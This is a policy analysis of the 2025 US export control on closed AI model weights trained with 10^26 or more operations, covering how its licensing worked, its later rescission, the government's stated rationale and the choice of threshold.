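# Why the United States moved to license closed AI model weights above 10^26 training operations

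## What the January 2025 rule did with model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department placed the first US export control on the weights of artificial intelligence (AI) models, the numbers a model learns in training. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Published weights needed no licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed the control from the regulations in November 2026.

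### Models, weights and training operations

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. Its developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it in code. The program produces nonsense until it is trained. During training, the developers feed in large quantities of data while an optimisation procedure scores the outputs and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, slightly to improve the next outputs. On the control list, BIS called the weights "parameters" and defined them as any value learned during training.

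According to BIS, the weights of an advanced model take thousands of advanced chips several months to produce, whereas architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered. The weights are stored as computer files, which are easy to copy. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machines and train it further, which makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards.

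Training operations are the arithmetic steps that go into training a model, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. For illustration, a chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. BIS counted later rounds of training towards the total, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on narrower material), but excluded collecting and preparing the data.

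Developers release models in two ways. They can keep the weights closed, on servers that they or a chosen partner control, and let outsiders send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Or they can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. US export law calls such weights "published" when their owner has made them available to the public without restriction on further distribution, and the control does not cover published weights.

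### How a US export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President power to regulate exports, and the Commerce Department exercises most of it. The department keeps the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. The number for model weights was 4E091. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. The same rules cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and a transfer between parties inside a foreign country.

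When an export requires a licence, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, which permits the export without an application if the transaction meets stated conditions. Otherwise, the exporter can apply to BIS, which reviews the application with other departments under a policy announced in advance. Under a presumption of approval, the application succeeds unless the reviewers find a reason against it, while under a presumption of denial it fails unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it.

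Under the long-standing position described by the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), transferring code out of the United States is an export, and so is offering it for download abroad. Letting foreigners use software that stays on a US server is not an export, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS took the same view of rented computing power in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. So a developer does not export a chatbot's weights when someone in Nairobi uses the chatbot on a server in Virginia. It does export them if it copies them to a server in Nairobi to give its customers there a faster service, even if it owns both servers.

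### What 4E091 required

BIS required a licence to export 4E091 weights to every destination, including close allies. It cited "regional stability", one of its standard grounds for controlling goods, and added an anti-terrorism ground for Iran, Syria and North Korea. BIS applied the requirement so widely because of the danger of diversion, since a single theft or improper resale could make a model permanently impossible to recover. The entry excluded published weights and the weights of closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model.

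BIS then took much of the burden off a favoured list of destinations, made up of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS judged that the governments of all these places had taken measures against diversion and that firms there were likely to use advanced AI in line with US interests. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India were not on the list.

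A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), was the only one available for 4E091 weights. Eligibility depended mainly on the nationality of the company receiving them. If the company and its ultimate parent were each headquartered in a listed destination, it could receive weights without a licence application anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The weights had to be stored in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres, and BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet them.

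An American developer could place its most advanced model in its own data centre in Brazil, or in one belonging to a US cloud company, without applying to BIS for a licence. This exemption mattered more to American developers than the worldwide licence requirement did. A Brazilian firm that wanted to hold the same weights in the same city would have had to apply, and could have expected a refusal.

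The document is inconsistent about how BIS would review license applications for these weights. In one passage of the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulations, BIS wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application." A page later, it announced a presumption of denial for destinations outside the list and a presumption of approval for those on it. The regulatory text, which is the part that binds exporters, is closer to the second passage, but its test depends on the company rather than the destination. Section 742.6(b)(14) presumes denial for end users with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed destinations, and it does not mention approval.

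| Who would hold the weights | Where | Position under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Japan or Brazil | No application needed under AIA, if the facility meets the security conditions |
| Brazilian company | Brazil | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| French subsidiary of a Brazilian company | France | Licence needed; the regulation presumes denial, the second preamble passage approval |
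| US company | China | Licence needed; the regulation sets no presumption, the second preamble passage presumes denial |

The wording would have made a difference only in the last two rows. Most applicants would have been unaffected, because a firm from a listed ally could normally use AIA, and a firm from elsewhere, operating at home, faced a presumption of denial on any reading. The wording was probably the result of hurried drafting. The preamble also places the presumption of denial in paragraph (a)(12) of the section, though it is in (b)(14), and the provision on foreign-made weights cites the review policy for chips instead of the one for weights.

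BIS also waived the licence requirement for releases to permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the other listed destinations, whatever the employee's nationality. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), even if it happens in the United States. Without the waiver, a developer would have needed licences for many of its own researchers.

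### Foreign models, cloud providers and remote users

A control on American weights alone would have let a developer in Paris or Abu Dhabi send equally capable weights anywhere. BIS closed that gap with a foreign direct product rule, through which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. The rule treated a data centre as a plant and its chips as major components. If those chips were on the US control list, weights trained on them were subject to US rules anywhere in the world. BIS believed that training a model on more than 10^26 operations required advanced chips and related equipment, and that many of the foreign developers attempting it used equipment made with US technology. A French company that had trained such a model in France would therefore have needed a US licence to send its weights to an Indian customer. The weights would have remained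 under US jurisdiction even after further training on uncontrolled machines.

Foreign firms can also rent the chips. A company from outside the listed destinations could use an American subsidiary to train a model in an American data centre, then send the weights home. BIS left cloud providers free to take such work, but it added red flag 28 to its published list of circumstances that should make an exporter cautious. A provider that helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or parent was outside the listed destinations should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to. A provider that ignored the red flag risked being treated as an accomplice if the weights left the country without a licence.

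BIS wrote that the rule imposed no new restrictions on using finished models remotely through apps and APIs. It presented this as part of the design, because controlling where the weights were stored could leave customers around the world free to use the models. For example, a company in Brazil that could not hold an American model's weights could still pay for remote access to the model.

Most of the rule concerned advanced chips rather than model weights. BIS also required a licence for these chips worldwide, with easy terms for the listed allies and a presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries. For most other countries, BIS capped the total computing power that could be imported under ordinary licences between 2025 and 2027, with larger allowances for data centres it had vetted.

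### From publication to rescission

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It wrote that the controls would "initially" apply at 10^26 training operations. The rule took legal effect on the day it was announced and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before taking comments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

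That date never had any practical effect. In a press release that exists in versions dated 12 May and 13 May, Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department had "announced" a rescission according to one version and "initiated" one according to the other. It had not actually rescinded the rule, since an agency must normally issue a new regulation to remove an existing one.

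The second regulation took eighteen months. A final rule apparently meant to rescind parts of the framework went to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but BIS withdrew it in mid-March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, what legal effect the press release had. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, GAO found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect and still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It also held that the blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. From May 2025, a developer that sent 4E091 weights abroad without a required licence would therefore have broken a regulation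 that the responsible agency had publicly promised not to enforce.

BIS formally rescinded the 2025 framework on 19 November 2026 with another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which stated that the framework had "never been enforced". Some of the chip provisions survive. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for chips. Nothing remains of the weight control. Gayed (2026), in an investor newsletter titled *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the deletions as entry 4E091, its licence requirement, the foreign direct product rule for weights, red flag 28, the AIA exception and the definition of "model weights".

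BIS's new controls in the same document cover chips and rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though US-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

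None of these measures replaces 4E091. As of December 2026, a US developer does not need a licence to send a model's closed weights to a customer in Brazil or India merely because the model was trained with 10^26 operations. BIS's general restrictions on particular end users, end uses and embargoed destinations still apply.

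## The case for licensing the strongest closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for the weight control over about seven pages of the preamble. It did not arrange them as a single argument, but they fit together as one, with five premises:

1. Stronger models will help people without specialist training to make chemical and biological weapons, and will support cyberattacks.
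2. Whoever holds a model's weights can more easily strip out the developer's safeguards.
3. The weights are the scarce part of a model. A rival can copy the architecture and code, but needs thousands of advanced chips to train weights of its own.
4. Anyone who has the weights can copy them instantly, and nobody can recall the copies, so a single diversion could be permanent.
5. People abroad can get most of the benefit of a model through apps and APIs, without holding the weights.

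BIS concluded that the government should check who would receive the strongest weights before they left the country. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it expected the danger to rise sharply at about that scale.

### How the argument works

BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting, so that non-experts could design and produce weapons at low cost. The troubleshooting matters most, because manuals and published papers already describe many laboratory procedures, but a novice whose experiment fails may have nobody to ask why. BIS also feared that cyberattackers would use the weights to develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. It also listed military uses and mass surveillance, which are mainly carried out by governments.

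Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights. They also filter questions and answers, keep usage logs, and employ staff who can close an abuser's account, but these safeguards are outside the weights. A thief who runs the model on private machines avoids the outside safeguards and can weaken the trained refusals with further training. BIS claimed only that having the weights makes it easier to get around the safeguards, which is hard to dispute.

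The claim about scarcity explains why BIS put a weight control into a rule that was mostly about chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If BIS had restricted only the chips, a country short of them could have imported trained weights instead.

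The White House had taken a similar view in October 2024. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classed weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would greatly lower the cost of recreating or using a model's capabilities. It added that other things might qualify under future methods.

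Weights are also harder to track than chips. BIS pointed to press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and thought the risk was greater with weights. Unlike a smuggled chip, which is in one place at a time and eventually wears out, a stolen file can be copied to many places within a day. BIS saw some risk even when a vetted company held the weights in an allied country with a strong export control system.

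BIS argued that the controls would not keep a useful technology from most of humanity, because people could still use the models remotely. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards and cut off a customer. But BIS also wrote that the world would realise the full benefits of advanced AI only if vetted organisations outside the United States could obtain large quantities of chips or the models themselves, because those organisations might find uses that American firms would miss.

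BIS offered those organisations the chips but not the weights. Under the regulation, reproduced in the online legal archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a Brazilian data-centre company could apply for a vetted status that let it import many more chips. The conditions of that status still barred it from keeping 4E091 weights in a Brazilian facility that it owned and operated. Remote access may well preserve most of a model's value, but BIS did not estimate how much.

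### What the threat assessments supported

BIS cited three government documents on the dangers of AI. They support its claim about weapons less firmly than BIS stated it.

BIS wrote that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had assessed that AI models could lower the barriers for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, but the source it cited, the annual threat assessment of 5 February 2024, contains no such statement (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2024). The intelligence agencies came closest in a sentence on the unintended consequences of AI, where they listed deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons but did not mention non-experts. In the paragraph on biological weapons, they attributed possible new threats to synthetic biology, genome editing and other technologies, without naming AI. They described a lower technical bar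 for newcomers only in relation to ransomware, and attributed it to cheap anonymous infrastructure and growing profits.

The agencies were more definite about what governments do with AI. They reported that China's military was researching it for missile guidance, target identification and autonomous systems, and they thought governments would probably exploit generative AI against critics living abroad. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to a Senate committee in March. In *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024), she warned that generative AI aided propaganda by letting foreign operatives write believable falsehoods in languages they had not mastered, but she did not connect AI with weapons.

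The intelligence agencies' annual assessment, which BIS cited, does not contain the claim. This is partly because the agencies write it mainly about the coming year, and BIS was worried about models that hardly anyone had yet trained. BIS had also consulted the agencies directly and may have seen classified judgements that supported the claim.

The Department of Homeland Security came closer in a report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the office finished the 24-page document in late April 2024 and that it became public on 21 June.

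Accounts of the report differ in how certain they make the department sound. Barr (2024) wrote in ABC News's *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* that AI "will" make such attacks easier to conceive and carry out. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* says that advances in AI "may" increase the risk, and BIS also used "may" when it summarised the report. Mary Ellen Callahan, who spoke for the office in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, said more bluntly that AI was going to lower the barriers for everyone, including malign actors. She also described the crux of the report as a balance between containing the risk and encouraging chemical and biological innovation.

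According to ExecutiveGov, the department was concerned about AI combined with limitations in US biological and chemical security regulations and their enforcement. If so, the government could reduce the danger by fixing those regulations, regardless of who held the weights.

In its October 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration was much more certain about the risk of theft than about the risk of weapons development. It wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own national security purposes. It wrote only that current and near-future AI systems "could pose" significant risks, and it ordered agencies to develop ways to assess those risks. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological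 or chemical weapons. Three agencies had 210 days, until late May 2025, to draw up a roadmap for classified tests of the same danger.

In the rule it published in January, BIS wrote that government experts had determined that more capable models "will enable" malicious actors to do things that pose profound risks. Some testing had probably taken place already, since the memorandum told agencies to advance classified evaluations, not to start them. But BIS made this definite prediction four months before the plan for measuring the danger was due. On the public record, the government had good reason to think that other states wanted the weights, and it had an informed fear of what a novice could do with them.

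### A worst case without a probability

BIS defended the presumption of denial by describing a worst case. It wrote that the potential risks from "even one case of diversion" were extreme, and gave the example of a terrorist organisation obtaining an advanced model's weights and, with them, possibly permanent access to everything the model could do. In its case for the control, BIS gave no estimate of how likely this was, how many deaths or how much damage it would cause, or how much business American developers might lose.

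Executive orders direct agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules and stress the importance of quantifying both. BIS cited those orders in the preamble and quantified the paperwork. It expected the whole rule, including its chip controls, to produce 800 extra filings, or about 395 hours of work at the 29.6 minutes BIS allows for an ordinary filing.

An agency can have good reason to act on a worst case that it cannot price. If a disaster is large enough and irreversible, a small chance of it justifies a considerable expense. But how small? Let q be the amount by which the control lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, H the harm that the catastrophe would do, and C the yearly cost of the control. The control is worth having if

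q × H > C.

If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the control costs $500 million a year, the control pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000. Both dollar figures are invented for illustration.

That condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because three things must happen for the control to make a difference. The weights must leak from a foreign data centre in a year when they would not have leaked from an American one. They must reach a group that wants to kill on a large scale. And the model must turn an attack that would have failed into one that succeeds. If the chances of these are 10%, 5% and 5%, then q is 1 in 4,000 and the control costs twice what it saves. If the third chance is 20% instead, q is 1 in 1,000 and the control saves twice what it costs. The tests that Biden ordered in October 2024 would have helped to estimate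 that third chance.

Another difficulty is that the terrorist group in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example is poorly placed to steal weights from a guarded data centre. It would gain the most from them, because it could never train a comparable model. A foreign intelligence service is better at theft but has less need of a model that helps amateurs. When the bureau announced the rule, officials had states at least as much in mind as terrorists. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of keeping the technology from foreign adversaries, and Matthew Borman, a senior export control official, spoke of weapons systems and other military activities. Terrorists would get weights stolen by a state only if the state passed them on or lost them in turn. That extra step is possible, given how easily files spread.

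BIS also did not follow its worst-case reasoning to its conclusion. If a single diversion would be intolerable, no American company should keep such weights in Brazil, yet licence exception AIA let American companies do so without applying for a licence. BIS allowed this because US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and because it regarded American leadership in AI as a national security interest in its own right. BIS therefore weighed the risk of diversion against commercial and strategic gains, as any regulator would, but it did not show how much importance it gave to each.

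### Buying time

BIS wanted the strongest weights to spread in stages, so that governments and developers could learn what the newest generation could do and develop safety measures while it was still held in a few secure places. It did not expect to keep these capabilities scarce forever. It predicted that foreign developers would keep releasing more powerful models, and it thought controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

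A delay is useful if the people who have to prepare use it. This argument is more modest than the one from irreversibility, but in some ways stronger, because it does not depend on preventing every theft or on any particular estimate of the harm.

For chips, BIS set the computing allowances for vetted foreign data centres about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. It set no fixed delay for weights. The control would stop applying to a closed model once an open model caught up with it, whether or not anyone had finished preparing.

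The Biden administration had listed several preparations in its October memorandum, including software to screen orders for synthetic DNA, checks on orders placed with automated laboratories, and medical countermeasures. The time these take varies greatly. A gene-synthesis company could install better screening software within a year, but a new vaccine or a stockpile of drugs would usually take longer.

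The argument from delay is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A stolen model that finds flaws in software loses much of its value as defenders use newer models to find and repair the same flaws. A stolen model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can still do so after better models exist. Unless laboratories, suppliers and hospitals have adapted in the meantime, a year's delay only postpones the danger. That has some value, but less than BIS promised when it spoke of developing mitigations first.

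### Guarding weights stored abroad

Companies from the listed allies could hold 4E091 weights abroad without applying for a licence, so BIS depended on their security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research institute RAND, had already examined how thieves might get at the weights of leading models and what it would take to protect them from a range of attackers. RAND argued that stolen weights would give an attacker the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, the product of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

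*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report co-written by Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to Irregular's summary. It estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded nation-state operations, and defines five levels of security.

RAND advised that if AI became much more capable within a few years, adequate security would require investment to begin immediately. Sella Nevo, another co-author, was making a forecast, as BIS was, and worried more about future models than existing ones. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo called it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, for instance because someone might misuse them to develop biological weapons.

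BIS addressed the threat of theft in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement 10, its guidelines for data centres, which AGORA reproduces. Paragraph 14 covers the building and its general computer security. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, along with nine further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. BIS prohibited windows in the core server areas and required either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Operators also had to base their security plans on an analysis of how likely an attack was and how much loss it would cause, in dollars or another measure, though BIS had published no such analysis for the control itself.

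Paragraph 18 required vetting for anyone with unescorted access to the data centre. Operators had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and look more closely at those who had worked for companies based in those countries. They also needed a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights or help others steal them.

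Paragraph 15 contains the AI-specific provisions. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated machines that no other organisation used, and keep records of how people used the model. It also had to determine how much output each channel that gave direct or indirect access to the weights needed for its proper purpose, then monitor the output and cap it at that rate. If the capped rate would still let all the weights out within six months, the operator could give access only through a narrow, well-defined API secured against extraction.

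This threshold is strict. Sending a 2-terabyte file over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, requires an average of about 127 kilobytes a second. Any channel that carried more than that would fall under the narrow-API requirement. A 10-gigabit network connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, could move the same file in under half an hour.

A chatbot that sends one user 200 characters a second would need more than 300 years to put out 2 terabytes of text. If it serves 10,000 users at once, it puts out 2 megabytes a second and reaches 2 terabytes in less than 12 days. BIS applied the test to each interface, apparently counting all its users together, so almost any popular chatbot would exceed the limit. The requirement would have demanded little of the operator there, because a chatbot's API already takes in and returns only text. It would have had more effect on internal channels,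 such as engineers' debugging tools and backup connections, where someone might otherwise copy the weights file directly.

The result also depends on which copy of the weights the operator measures. Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality. This would shrink the 2-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about six and a half weeks at 127 kilobytes a second. BIS did not specify whether the operator should assume a compressed copy, or explain in the preamble's discussion of weights why it chose six months. Six months does fit the argument from delay, because a model that takes longer than that to steal will have lost part of its lead by the time the thief has it.

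These were serious precautions by commercial standards, but BIS did not specify which attackers in RAND's range, from petty criminals to nation states, a facility had to be able to resist. The conditions also applied only to exports, so a developer that kept its weights on its own servers in the United States did not have to meet them, even though a foreign intelligence service could still try to steal the weights there.

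## The case for drawing the line at 10^26 operations

The licence requirement and the security conditions both began at 10^26 training operations. President Biden had used the same number in October 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government about their models. BIS said it used this number for the weight control because weaker models had already spread too widely to control, and because government experts expected models at 10^26 to be much more dangerous.

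### A number first used for reporting

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections for the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Commerce was to decide which models qualified and update its criteria regularly. Until it set those criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

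Officials set the main threshold just above the models that existed. One told reporters that it would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation, according to CIO Dive. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, left a White House briefing on the order with the same understanding. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated copy of the order, he wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to leaked information, which is a fifth of the threshold.

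The fivefold gap between GPT-4 and the 10^26 threshold was small for such a fast-moving industry. Scharre thought the operations used to train large models were doubling about every 10 months. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, cites an estimate of six months from the research organisation Epoch. A fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a leading developer would reach 10^26 around May 2024 on Epoch's figure and around February 2025 on Scharre's.

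The White House does not appear to have published a calculation behind the number. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for overseeing the most capable models, comes closest to a rationale, but it gives 10^26 as an example of where a line might go and makes no "definite recommendation". It also suggests exempting every model below about 10^26, so that small companies and universities would know the rules did not apply to them. The paper first appeared in July 2023, but this wording comes from a November revision, so it may have followed the order rather than inspired it.

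The 10^26 line was appealing partly because only rich companies could reach it. *Frontier AI Regulation* put the computing cost of a 10^26 model near or above $100 million. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, thought very few American companies had spent that much on a single training run. Many more had spent over $10 million, roughly the price of 10^25 operations, the line the European Union chose for its AI Act.

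California's 2024 bill SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10^26 training operations with a minimum cost of $100 million. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, defended the 10^26 threshold in *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. He argued that it exempted many models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm.

Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) both call the threshold arbitrary. The exact figure was arbitrary in that officials could have given the same explanation for 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. But their range of choices was narrow, because they wanted a line above GPT-4 that the next models would cross.

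### From reports to licences

BIS sent companies a first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September, it proposed requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and left biological models to a separate survey. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and wrote that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

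President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS finalized the proposal. The revocation did not affect the weight control, because BIS had issued it a week earlier under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act.

Once BIS used the number in an export control, getting it wrong could do more harm. If a reporting threshold is too low, some companies fill in unnecessary forms. BIS expected its proposed reports to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. If a licensing threshold is too low, American developers lose foreign customers for harmless models, and if it is too high, dangerous weights leave the country unchecked. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a threshold in operations may work best as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer evaluation. Biden had used 10^26 that way, but BIS attached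 a presumption of denial to it for most foreign recipients and made no exception for models that had passed an evaluation.

A licence requirement also gives companies more reason to stay below the threshold than a reporting requirement does. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in Henshall's article that companies might build models with similar performance just below the threshold to avoid reporting.

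Reusing the 10^26 threshold still had practical advantages. Developers usually plan the size of a training run in advance, so they can tell whether a model will be covered. The largest developers were already checking their plans against that number. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as a standard for extra scrutiny. A different number for exports would have needed its own justification.

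BIS did not carry over the lower threshold, 10^23 operations, that Biden's order had set for biological models. Tim Fist of CNAS had thought that threshold made "a lot of sense", because narrow biological models were a clear way for someone to do great harm in the near term. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^23 cost about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford. When BIS explained the weight control, its main example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical or biological data. Yet a company could have trained such a model with 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold in Biden's order, and sent the weights abroad without a licence under 4E091. BIS may have thought that models so cheap to train were impossible to contain, but it did not explain the omission.

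### The argument that weaker models had already spread

An export control works only if the buyer cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. If a French or Chinese developer will supply similar weights, a US licence requirement means the American seller loses a customer and the buyer still gets a comparable model. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied this reasoning to every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It wrote that a control would be ineffective because companies already stored the weights of these models around the world and foreign sources offered such models. It did not name a model, a storage site or a foreign developer.

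The point about storage is weak. On the same page of the preamble, BIS judged that developers held the most advanced closed weights closely. Nearly all closed models were then below 10^26, so the two statements must have covered many of the same models. Both can be true if developers kept copies in guarded data centres in several countries. But then developers still controlled the weights, and BIS could have required a licence before they gave a copy to someone new.

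The point about foreign sources is better, though some of BIS's other findings limit it. BIS believed that developers of closed models had private techniques for getting more capability from the same number of operations. An American closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might therefore be much better than a foreign open model trained with the same number. BIS also judged that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. So unless a foreign company was offering closed weights of equal quality, the strongest American models below the line could do things that a foreign buyer could not get elsewhere. BIS still required no license for their weights, and it published no comparison of the leading American and foreign models that could have shown how large this gap was.

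BIS was better placed to limit foreign competition above 10^26 operations than below it. Its foreign direct product rule covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips, so BIS could hope to restrict foreign substitutes as well as American models. At smaller scales, a foreign developer was more likely to manage with chips outside US control. This is a good practical reason to start a control near 10^26, although BIS did not offer it.

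### The forecast about the next generation

BIS's other reason was its prediction that models trained with 10^26 operations "will significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. It wrote that technical experts across the government agreed on this, and that models below 10^26 had already "shown concerning capabilities".

The evidence BIS published supports a more modest inference, that a model trained with 10^26 operations would usually be better than a similar one trained with a tenth as many. BIS cited a general consensus that a model performs better with more training operations if its architecture stays the same, and it noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models several-fold each year. How closely the count tracks dangerous abilities is a separate question. Even if it tracks them closely, steady improvement gives no reason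 to expect the barriers to fall at 10^26 rather than at 3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26.

BIS did not say how many experts it had consulted, what it had asked them, or whether they had tested any model near that size. It did not describe the concerning capabilities or say how much easier an attack would have to become to count as significantly easier. It also did not compare 10^26 with any other threshold.

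BIS may not have been free to publish some of this. Biden's order called for companies to hand over the results of red-team tests, including tests on biological weapons and on finding software flaws, and BIS had been collecting answers since its January 2024 survey. BIS explained in the Federal Register that the Defense Production Act requires it to keep such answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. The experts may therefore have seen worrying results from models still in development. Confidentiality would explain why BIS did not publish any company's scores, but BIS could still have described in general terms what the experts had looked at.

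Others who took the danger seriously were less sure that anyone could predict it so precisely. According to *Frontier AI Regulation*, there was no rigorous way to tell before training whether a model would have broad and dangerous capabilities. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that it was difficult to predict when new kinds of ability would emerge. Biden used softer language than BIS in an order on AI infrastructure the same month, writing of capabilities that future models "may possess" and of the further work needed to evaluate them.

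The forecast had some outside support. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee in July 2023 that a straightforward extrapolation of existing systems pointed to AI greatly accelerating work on biological weapons within two or three years. That would be between mid-2025 and mid-2026, when models above 10^26 operations were likely to be in use. Amodei knew more than most people about what was coming, but he was also extrapolating, and he forecast dates rather than numbers of operations.

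A better defence of 10^26 does not depend on the experts' prediction. People had used and tested models up to roughly that size for months or years without a catastrophe, but they had almost no experience with larger ones. A cautious government could draw the line where that experience ended, without claiming to know that the danger began there. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes 10^26 in much this way, as a line above the frontier, where new capabilities are hard to predict. It also warns that models at 10^25 may already be dangerous and that a line at 10^24 might create unnecessary burdens.

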